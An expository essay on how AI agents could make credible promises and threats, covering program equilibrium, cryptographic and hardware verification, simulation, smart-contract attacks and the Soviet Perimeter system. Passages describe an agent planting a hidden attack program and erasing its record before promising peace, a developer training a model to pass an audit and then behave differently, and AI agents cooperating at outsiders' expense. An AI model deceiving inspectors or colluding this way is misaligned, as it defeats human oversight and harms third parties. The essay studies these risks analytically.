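States have no court that can enforce their promises, but computer programs might not need one. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

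In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a program that could read the other's code before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

If both players submit this program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If only one player submits it, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation here does not require repeated play or an outside enforcer. The program only compares two texts, so it also avoids the circular problem of each side trying to predict the other's prediction.

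The rule is fragile for the same reason. A program that behaved identically but had one differently named variable would not count as a match, and both players would get 1. Two developers who had never coordinated would be unlikely to write identical code.

The program is meant to produce cooperation, but it carries a threat as well as a promise because it defects against anyone who submits different code. Tennenholtz generalised this to other games with programs that follow an agreed plan and punish anyone who departs from it. The punishment limits the deviating player to the most it can secure when everyone else tries to minimise its payoff. Any plan that gives each player at least that much can be stable.

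### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to other kinds of conditional commitment. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive only towards tough ones. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one.

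Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoided this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment as written, rather than on the action it produces. Each advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop could publish.

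They also studied games in which the players do best by taking turns. In one such game, each player can fight or give in. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give in, neither gets anything. The players can average 5 each if exactly one of them fights and each is equally likely to be the one. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both give in, and the best average they can both reach is about 3.1.

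The solution is a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the commitment devices add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks. If the result is below one half, the first player fights and the second gives in; otherwise, the second fights and the first gives in. If the players submit different agreements, both devices fight, so neither player gains by refusing the lottery.

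Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of voluntary conditional commitments that can support every feasible outcome giving each player at least what it can secure alone. The commitments are voluntary because either player may still play the original game without committing. They called the result a folk theorem because it matches a well-known theorem about repeated games, but their result requires only a single encounter.

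The theorem is encouraging because it sets no fixed limit on how much the players can cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will. In the fighting game, the devices can support an outcome where each player gets 5. They can also support a lottery that gives one player 8 and the other 2, because the second player could do no better by refusing. They can even support an outcome where each player gets 2, which is what they get without commitments. In the earlier threat game, the theorem covers both the outcome where the target pays nothing and the one where it pays the full 4 units.

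Players therefore still have to settle on one of many stable outcomes. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. People usually agree on a contract by talking first, but talking is less likely to help when each side wants a different contract and can commit to its choice before they talk.

An outcome that is good for the players may be bad for others. When competing shops all promise to match one another's prices, none of them gains by cutting its own, and in some markets the best choice for each is to charge what a monopolist would. The shops avoid a price war, but their customers pay more. AI agents that could easily make such commitments might also avoid conflict with one another at the expense of people outside their agreement.

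Private information limits what conditional commitments alone can achieve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that players with private information can reach only those outcomes in which no player would gain by acting as if their information were different. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that can reveal private information under set conditions, and proves that the players can then avoid waste under certain assumptions. Such a device might have helped Japan in 1904 if it could have revealed Japan's strength to Russia only after Russia had bound itself not to use the information in a war.

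### Conflicts that commitment would and would not remove

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) classified the reasons rational artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems might fight. They asked whether systems capable enough to fight would also be capable enough to avoid fighting. They concluded that making credible commitments and disclosing private information could remove some kinds of conflict but not others.

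| Cause of conflict | Example | Can commitment and disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Japan and Russia in 1904 | Yes, if the agents are capable enough |
| Inability to commit | The declining and rising states | Yes, if the agents are capable enough |
| Miscoordination | Two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% | Not by themselves |
| A preference for conflict | An agent that values its rival's losses | Not by themselves |

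Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to settle on the same stable outcome, even though one exists that would leave them all better off. Better commitment devices can make this problem worse, as with the two demands for 60%. The last cause is spite, since a spiteful agent may not regard the conflict as a loss. If so, there is no agreement that both sides would prefer to conflict, and a binding promise can't help.

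Clifton and colleagues also identified two obstacles to removing even the first two causes. Fully credible commitment and disclosure may be too hard to compute, and competition early in AI development may make it risky to adopt the technology that would allow them. An AI that opens itself to inspection before its rivals do might reveal a weakness. An AI that tries to do what its owners want might not avoid the problem either, because it might lock in a poor bargaining method before anyone had examined that method properly.

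### When promises do more good than threats do harm

The models so far allow a rough comparison. Suppose that without commitment devices, two states would go to war with probability *w* because they couldn't trust each other's promises. Devices would prevent that war, but each state would also try to bind itself to an extreme demand. If each device works with probability *q*, the states would clash with probability *q*², as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. If the two wars would be equally destructive, the devices reduce the expected damage only when *w* is greater than *q*². Devices that work half the time therefore help only if the chance of war was above 25%, and devices that work 90% of the time help only if it was above 81%.

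This comparison assumes the worst about how the states would bargain. Clashes would be rarer, and the devices would help in many more cases, if each state could see the other's commitment in time and was willing to adjust, or if the states agreed beforehand on what counted as a fair division. But the comparison also leaves out threats from third parties that gain access to the same devices. Binding promises are therefore more valuable between a few identifiable rivals already close to war than among many strangers mostly at peace.

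A state that dismantles a weapon, or builds AI that cannot design one, has made a promise that it can't easily turn into a threat. Governments could encourage commitments like these without spreading automatic triggers for weapons, which serve threats at least as well as promises. However, a state that gives up a weapon also gives up whatever protection it provided.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. In the power-shift example, the promise has to be binding before the declining state decides whether to attack. If the rising state needs another year to build a reliable commitment device, the declining state has a reason to attack during that year, even if both would have accepted the promise once it could be made binding.

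## How AI systems could make their commitments believable

How soon AI systems could make a promise or a threat believable depends on how they bind themselves and how others can check that they are bound. Leskelä classified the possible methods, looking for ones that would suit many kinds of commitment, work for many AI designs and be worth the resources they require. Every method she considered has potentially serious drawbacks.

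### Readable code and internals

Early writers on AI safety often imagined that an AI system would bind itself by rewriting its code so that it keeps its word, and that other systems or a trusted third party would check by reading the code. Program equilibrium depends on this kind of access. Leskelä doubted that this approach would suit systems like today's, which emerge from training and may be as opaque as brains. Separately trained AIs may also lack anything like the shared evolutionary history that helps humans understand one another. She thought later systems might redesign themselves to be more readable, because others would then offer them better deals.

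*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) supports her doubt about current systems. It describes a neural network's strategy as millions of parameters that other agents can't make sense of. In the paper's method, each agent's strategy is ordinary program code, which a large language model interprets for the other side. This could make Tennenholtz's approach less fragile, since a language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing.

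But no general method can predict what every program will do, and a language model's reading of a program is only approximate. The program also has to make the decisions itself, because reading it reveals little about any hard choices it passes to a neural network.

### Proving which program is running

Cryptographers have worked on the more limited problem of proving which program produced an output, without explaining why the program behaves as it does. A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to a model, which, like a sealed envelope, hides the model from others and prevents the developer from swapping it later. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how the developer can then supply a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about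 the model.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses proofs of this kind to tie an agent's identity to its program. These proofs are slow to produce, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that proving a full run of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 120 seconds. It proposes running the model again on the recorded input and proving only that the two outputs are similar enough. That takes less than a second, but someone has to carry out the second run honestly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to the model and to a record of its computation, then reveals only parts of the record in a randomised test.

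Hardware can also help show others what code an AI system is running. Some chips have a protected area and can sign a statement about the code running inside it, which engineers call attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that attestation alone tells others little if the code is secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that some code is safe, but not that the agent others are dealing with is running it. The survey describes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. An audit covers code with a particular digital fingerprint, and the chip attests that code with this fingerprint is running now.

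The result is only as reliable as the audit. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can train a model that passes a certified audit and behaves very differently afterwards. This is a serious problem for commitments because promises and threats often concern situations that have never come up before.

An agent could also attach a proof to each of its actions showing that the action satisfies an agreed formal policy, as Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. A bank could then reject any payment order that arrived without a proof. The method suits exact rules, such as a spending limit, better than a promise to bargain fairly. It also works only if someone can block actions that lack a proof, which the victim of a cyberattack can't do. If an agent breaks a promise to pay on Friday by doing nothing, there is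 no action to block.

### What the code doesn't show

Someone who fully understands an agent's code could still be wrong about what the agent will do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the other party might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Attestation makes both harder, but it covers only the code running when the chip signs. The owner may still be able to unplug the machine before the agent has to keep its promise.

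As Leskelä warned, the agent may also have started a process before anyone inspected it. Suppose that agent A plants a program on a distant server to attack B next month, erases its own record of this, and then promises B peace. B could read every line of A's code and correctly conclude that A is sincere, but the program would still attack B.

An AI agent's promises are also harder to believe because its owner can copy or replace it. If one copy promises not to compete for a contract, the owner can start another copy that has promised nothing, or switch to a new version. The promise has to restrict the use of something the owner can't duplicate, such as a sum of money or the controls of a weapon.

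Finally, an agent that opens itself to inspection may give away its owner's secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could have an advantage over people, who can't forget at will, because an AI could commit to erasing private information that others reveal to it. An AI inspector that did this could read a rival's code at less risk to the rival, but it would have to prove that no other copy of the information remained.

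### Arbitrators and networks of trust

Agents that can't verify one another's intentions might build a system that can. Leskelä describes a shared arbitrator with no goals of its own and far more computing power than any of the agents sharing it. It would examine an agent's intentions and tell the others whether to believe them, but it would not punish anyone. The agents would watch its construction to make sure that none of them biased it.

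The main problem is the amount of resources an examination would take. Leskelä notes that researchers with billions of neurons still mostly fail to understand a worm with 302, so an arbitrator might have to be enormously more capable than its members. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since an arbitrator could run an AI's program in invented situations, which nobody could do with a worm. But if an examination takes 30 units of resources and the agreement it allows is worth 20, the members won't fund it. Leskelä adds that agents might need the arbitrator only until they had made their most valuable commitments.

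A network of partial trust might take fewer resources. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a history together. A and C can then confirm their agreements through B. But trust weakens with each link. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of three links is free of errors only 73% of the time. The intermediary may also have its own reasons to lie. Leskelä expects commitment to be much easier between some pairs of agents than others.

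### Automatic mechanisms and delegates

An agent that is too complex for others to check can hand its commitment to a simple mechanism, which they can check by looking at how it works. Companies do something similar when they make investments they can't reverse, as do armies when they mobilise troops that would be expensive to recall. The Soviet Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation is a more extreme case. A simple mechanism can fail because it reacts to a situation its builders didn't foresee, or because a clever builder left a way around it that a less capable observer overlooks. It also can't express most of the agreements that agents would want to make.

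Strategic delegation is more flexible. The agent appoints a representative whose own incentives favor carrying out the commitment. For example, an owner who cares about profit might give in to a new competitor rather than fight a price war. If the owner hires a manager whose only job is to keep the company in the market, the manager will fight, and a competitor who knows this may stay away.

In the threat game, the threatener lost 1 unit by punishing a refusal, so it didn't punish. Suppose it appoints a delegate that earns a bonus of 2 for each refusal it punishes. If the delegate also bears the loss of 1, it gains 1 by punishing, and the threat becomes credible. But the target can also appoint a delegate, with orders to pay nothing whatever the damage. If each side appoints its delegate without knowing about the other's, the target's delegate refuses, the threatener's delegate punishes the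 refusal, and the threatener and target lose 9 units between them.

Others can check a delegate by looking at its incentives, but they also need to know that the owner can't secretly change those incentives. Leskelä points out that a delegate as complex as its owner may be just as hard to interpret. The owner could train a simpler delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training, but enforcing the resulting agreement would probably still require a more general agent.

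### Reputation

An agent that expects to meet the same partners again, or whose record is public, has a reason to keep its word even without a commitment device. Others can judge its reliability from its past behaviour. Leskelä's main objection is that good behaviour when little is at stake is weak evidence of good behaviour when a lot is. An agent whose future business is worth 500 units won't cheat to gain 10, but it may cheat to gain 1,000. If one agent might eliminate the others altogether, it has no future business with them to protect. Where possible, partners can reduce the temptation by dividing a large deal into many small ones.

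AI agents are easy to create and discard, so an agent with a bad record could return under another name. Hammond and colleagues propose giving agents unique identifiers to make reputations possible. They acknowledge that an agent could use its identifier to build a reputation for carrying out threats. They expect this to be less practical in many cases, because the agent would have to bear the losses from carrying out its threats and escape later punishment.

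### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

All these methods leave the observer with some doubt. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

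| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader is mild** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by being mild, whatever the follower does. The follower then resists, and each gets a payoff of 4. If the follower can see the choice, the leader does better by being tough, because the follower will yield and the leader will get 5.

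Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the follower is sure the leader will be tough, it will treat a signal of "mild" as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader could switch to being mild and get 6. Toughness therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in which both make definite choices. In the only such equilibrium, each gets 4, as they would if the follower saw nothing.

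van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring equilibria in which players choose partly at random. In the example, there is one where the leader is tough 99% of the time. The follower always yields to a "tough" signal and yields to a "mild" one just under half the time. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the signal is right at least three times in four. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with more players, too, at least one outcome of the noiseless game nearly always survives a little noise.

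Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium players will reach. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, simulated players who learn or evolve and found that they often end up at the outcome where the first mover has no advantage. People did not end up there when Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, each time with a new partner. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders made the tough choice in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. The noise seems to have made leaders slower to adopt the tough choice without taking away their advantage.

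Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, recount Várdy's 2004 finding that if a follower must pay to see what the leader did, any cost, however small, destroys the value of commitment when players make definite choices. A follower who is already sure what the leader did has no reason to pay. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer answer that real observers are almost never completely sure, so they will pay something to look, and the leader can still benefit from commitment.

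The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose that in the threat game, binding itself lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 unit, and the target's check is right 99% of the time. In one equilibrium, the threatener never binds itself and the target refuses whatever the check shows. In another, the threatener binds itself 99% of the time and the target nearly always gives in. About one threat in 400 then ends in punishment because the check wrongly showed that the threatener was unbound. Slightly unreliable checks therefore don't rule out threats, and they add a small risk of harm that perfect checks would avoid.

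### Simulating the other side

An agent that can't understand another's program might still be able to run it. Kovařík and colleagues studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each earn $25,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she keeps it in the bank.

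Suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to test the AI for $7,000. If she always tested it, Bobble would never cheat, and then she would have no reason to pay for the test. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice tests five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If the test cost $1,000, Alice would use it just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. There is also an equilibrium where Alice walks away without testing.

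Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation, if it uses few enough resources, can make both players better off when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can hurt them. Suppose that one driver in Chicken always simulates the other's program before deciding. The second driver's owner can submit a program that drives straight, knowing that the simulation will reveal this and the first driver will swerve. Simulation thus lets the second driver show that it is committed. A target that always simulates the system threatening it is in the same position as the first driver. Simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is voluntary and uses no resources, because the other side knows that the simulator can simulate it.

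Simulation can also harm both players. In another example, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, but one of them could use simulation to guess the other's password and steal the profits. The second partner foresees this and declines, so neither earns anything. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals the odds of each choice but not the choice itself, so a password picked at random would stay safe.

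These models assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. The models also assume that the simulator always chooses its best response to what the simulation shows, which leaves out agents that refuse to give in to threats on principle. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied such simulation with AI agents in real strategic settings.

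### Smart contracts that leave others worse off

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that its creator can no longer control once it is running. On most blockchains anyone can read it, so others can see what it does and that it is binding. It mostly stores and allocates funds, so its uses are limited. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player such a contract is equivalent to making that player a Stackelberg leader, who commits first while the other responds. When a player uses a contract this way to change the outcome of a game, researchers call it a Stackelberg attack.

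Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, describe an attack on a seller. Suppose three bidders want two identical items, they value an item at 6, 8 and 10 respectively, and everyone knows these values. Normally the two highest bidders each offer just over 6, and the seller receives about 12. But the bidder who values an item at 10 can first publish a contract committing to bid next to nothing if the other two bind themselves to bidding even less, and just over 6 otherwise.

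| Bidder's value | Gain in the ordinary auction | Average gain under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

The first bidder gets one item almost free, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second. All three do better than in the ordinary auction, so the other two accept the contract, and the seller receives almost nothing. The attack fails if the bidders' values are too far apart. If the lowest value were 3 instead of 6, the middle bidder would gain 5 in the ordinary auction but only 4 under the contract, so it would refuse.

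The victim can also be the person who receives the demand. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines an escrow contract, which holds deposits from a buyer and a seller until they complete a sale. Suppose the buyer values the item at 10, pays 6, and loses a deposit of 3 if she falsely claims that it was the wrong item. The seller binds himself to sending the wrong item unless she binds herself to making that false claim. If she refuses, the sale fails and she gains nothing. If she complies, she gains 1 instead of the 4 she would gain from an ordinary sale. Her loss brings the seller no extra gain, so he would need some malice to attempt this. A different escrow contract, which brings in an outside judge for disputes, proved immune.

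A third party can sometimes block such an attack with a counter-threat, but Landis and Schwartzbach show that it can't if it commits last. This gives third parties a reason to commit early as well. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) describes the early smart-contract attacks as theoretical. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that these attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

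### Are threats easier to prove than promises?

Leskelä argued that threats and cooperation may need completely different means of commitment. Many ways of proving one's intentions require some work from the other side, which the target of a threat can refuse to do. Human institutions also support threats less well than cooperation, since a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, she argued, because they suit destructive threats but may be unable to express complex trade agreements.

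Her first point applies to any method that the parties must set up together. An arbitrator could refuse to certify threats, and Leskelä thinks this rule would benefit the arbitrator's members on average. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that jointly simulate their own situation, including the simulations within it, and proves that this is equivalent to playing a repeated game. Each agent must choose to take part, so the target of a threat could stay out.

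The point is weaker for smart contracts and attestations, because a threatener can publish them without anyone's help. The target only has to look, and it has a reason to look once a threat may exist. Suppose the target in the threat game thinks there is a 30% chance that the threatener is bound. It loses an average of 2.4 units if it refuses without looking, but only 1.2 if it looks and gives in only to a bound threatener. Refusing to look, like any policy of refusal, works only if threateners learn of it and believe it in time, so the target would have to make a credible commitment of its own.

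Her second point has more support, partly because threats often need less proof than promises. An agent gives up little when its threat works, so it can threaten so much harm that even a small chance of punishment is enough. Keeping a promise means handing over the reward, which makes large rewards harder to offer. An agent that asks for 4 units now and promises 5 later has to convince the other side that it is at least 80% likely to deliver.

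A threatener can also decide what counts as compliance. Landis and Schwartzbach note that a contract that forces others to adopt a certain program only has to check that what they submit matches the required text exactly, without analyzing what it does. Agents that want to cooperate can use the same check, but they have to agree on the text first.

Crude mechanisms can support some promises equally well. For example, an agent can put down a deposit that it loses if it pays late. But crude mechanisms can't handle threats with complicated demands, and they may not convince the victim that complying will keep it safe. A victim can easily understand a device that releases stolen files unless a payment arrives by noon, but the device can't show that the thief has no second copy.

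## Automated nuclear retaliation as a commitment device

Crude commitment mechanisms suit destructive threats. The most destructive mechanism any government has built is probably Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation. Its purpose was defence, but an aggressor could use the same idea. A leader whose nuclear threats nobody believes could hand the launch decision to a computer and tell the world.

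### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

In the threat game, the threatener would lose just 1 unit by punishing a refusal, and that was enough to make the threat fail. A state that uses nuclear weapons against a rival that can strike back may lose all its cities, so the rival has much better reason to doubt the threat. Nuclear threats against countries without nuclear weapons are also open to doubt, because the attacker could expect heavy political and economic penalties. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites work by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything but self-defence.

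A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to believe, but some doubt remains because destroying the attacker would not bring back the people it killed, and the leaders who would order the retaliation may be dead or cut off from their forces.

A computer could remove both doubts. It can act after its owners are dead, and it considers the consequences only if someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken. But people would still have to design the system, switch it on and not override it, and leaders may be reluctant to give up that much control.

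### Leaving something to chance

Schelling had a different solution, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance" and strategists call brinkmanship. A state takes steps that might lead to war by accident, rather than threatening to start one on purpose, and keeps the danger going until the other side gives in.

Suppose two nuclear states claim a territory worth 30 units to the first and 10 to the second, and each would lose 1,000 units in a war. If the first state threatened to start a war over the territory, the second would not believe it. But suppose the first puts its forces on such high alert that each day brings a 2% chance of an accidental war. Each side's expected loss is then 20 units per day. The second state would rather give up the territory and lose 10, while the first would accept a day of danger to gain 30. The threat can work even though neither state would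 ever choose war. It is still a gamble, because if the second state holds out for two days, the first will have accepted an expected loss of about 40 units for a territory worth 30.

Schwartz and Horowitz list other ways to raise the risk, such as giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. In all of them, barring a malfunction, a person must still decide to fire. An automated threat removes that decision and ties the danger to a particular act. If the machine works perfectly, a target that avoids that act is safe, whereas brinkmanship endangers both sides until one of them gives way.

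### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared a surprise attack that would kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system meant for that case. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, add detail. Together, the three accounts give the following steps.

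1. In a crisis, the high command switches the system on by sending a preliminary command. This includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and there are no more signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down.
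4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the duty officer decides to launch, command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order. The missiles that have survived in their silos then launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test.

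Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the command missiles, which are one of many channels for a launch order. The popular name, Dead Hand, fits the whole arrangement that lets reserve command posts order a launch if they have lost contact with the leadership and confirmed an attack.

### Whether a person makes the final decision

Former officials disagree about step 4. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in a 1992 interview that nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*). A year later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yarynich also told Thompson that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs.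 David Hoffman gives the same account in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

Podvig cites stronger evidence, a Soviet document containing a complaint that a proposal for an automatic mode had received too little attention. So a human officer almost certainly kept the final decision in the 1980s, though that may no longer be true. Victor Khalin, a retired general who helped upgrade one of the command posts after 2005, has written that the system there can work with or without an operator. Podvig thinks it could already do so in the 1980s.

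He also doubts that this makes much difference. An officer inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a wire from the light to the lock. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would launch if he were alone in the bunker, Yarynich couldn't say. Such hesitation makes retaliation less certain, but an attacker that could lose its country has a very low critical risk, so even an officer who was as likely to refuse as to launch would be enough to deter it.

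### A deterrent that nobody announced

Perimeter's greater weakness as a deterrent was its secrecy. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack because Moscow has not yet announced it. In reality, Soviet leaders never announced Perimeter. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time. The system can hardly have deterred American leaders who did not know it existed. The United States, by contrast, told the Soviet Union that it kept aircraft in the air whose crews could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

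The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret partly because it feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and another former official gave Thompson a second reason, that the system was meant mainly to restrain Soviet leaders. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who feared losing the power to retaliate would have a reason to launch on an ambiguous signal. With Perimeter on, he could wait, and if the warning proved false, he could switch the system off again.

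On this account, Perimeter made war less likely without the enemy knowing about it, because it reassured Soviet leaders. The evidence is what two insiders said more than twenty years later, and one of them was proud of having built the system. Still, the argument is sound, if limited, because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early.

### Automated threats in a survey experiment

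No state has openly used an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. He announces that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries.

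In one version, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch fully automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. In the automated version, they have also confirmed that the launch system is switched on.

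In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stressing that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision from the second study, since this wording might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

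The table gives the effect of automation compared with human control.

| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

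In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated version. But between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many respondents felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia or thought that Russia was bluffing. Another group read a vaguer nuclear threat, which was less credible and less effective than either explicit threat.

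Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would have drawbacks for Russia by making it seem more threatening, raising support for military spending and reducing support for British nuclear disarmament. The first study found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go.

### Why the MPs' answers are puzzling

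The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, yet automation made them less willing to defy it. This doesn't fit the critical-risk rule, under which the same chance of punishment should lead to the same decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations: the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar technology, and nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis. But uncertainty alone would not matter to someone who compares average losses, because a chance that is equally likely to be 9% or 69% is as bad, on average, as a chance known to be 39%. The first explanation therefore works only if MPs give extra weight to the worst case, and Schwartz and Horowitz compare them to Pascal, who argued that it was wise to believe in God just in case. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that retreating from an unprecedented automatic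 system would be easier to justify to voters. Automation would then give politicians an excuse to back down without making the threat more believable.

The nine-point difference among MPs could also be due to chance. It amounts to ten or eleven MPs, and the second public study found no significant effect on the same question with about nine times as many people. However, each MP saw both versions, which makes a small sample more informative. The experiments give fairly good evidence that the British public finds automated threats more believable, and weaker evidence that automation makes anyone back down. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects "meaningful but modest" in an August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

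In all three studies, the target also knew that Russia's system was on. Russia would struggle to convince a real target of this. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, a public that saw a one in four chance that Russia was telling the truth would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12.3.

A target could reasonably doubt a state's claim to have automated nuclear retaliation, because if automation helps states coerce others, they have a reason to pretend they have it. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Cryptographic proofs and attestation might let a state show what the program does without revealing the code, but the target would also need to know that the program was connected to real missiles.

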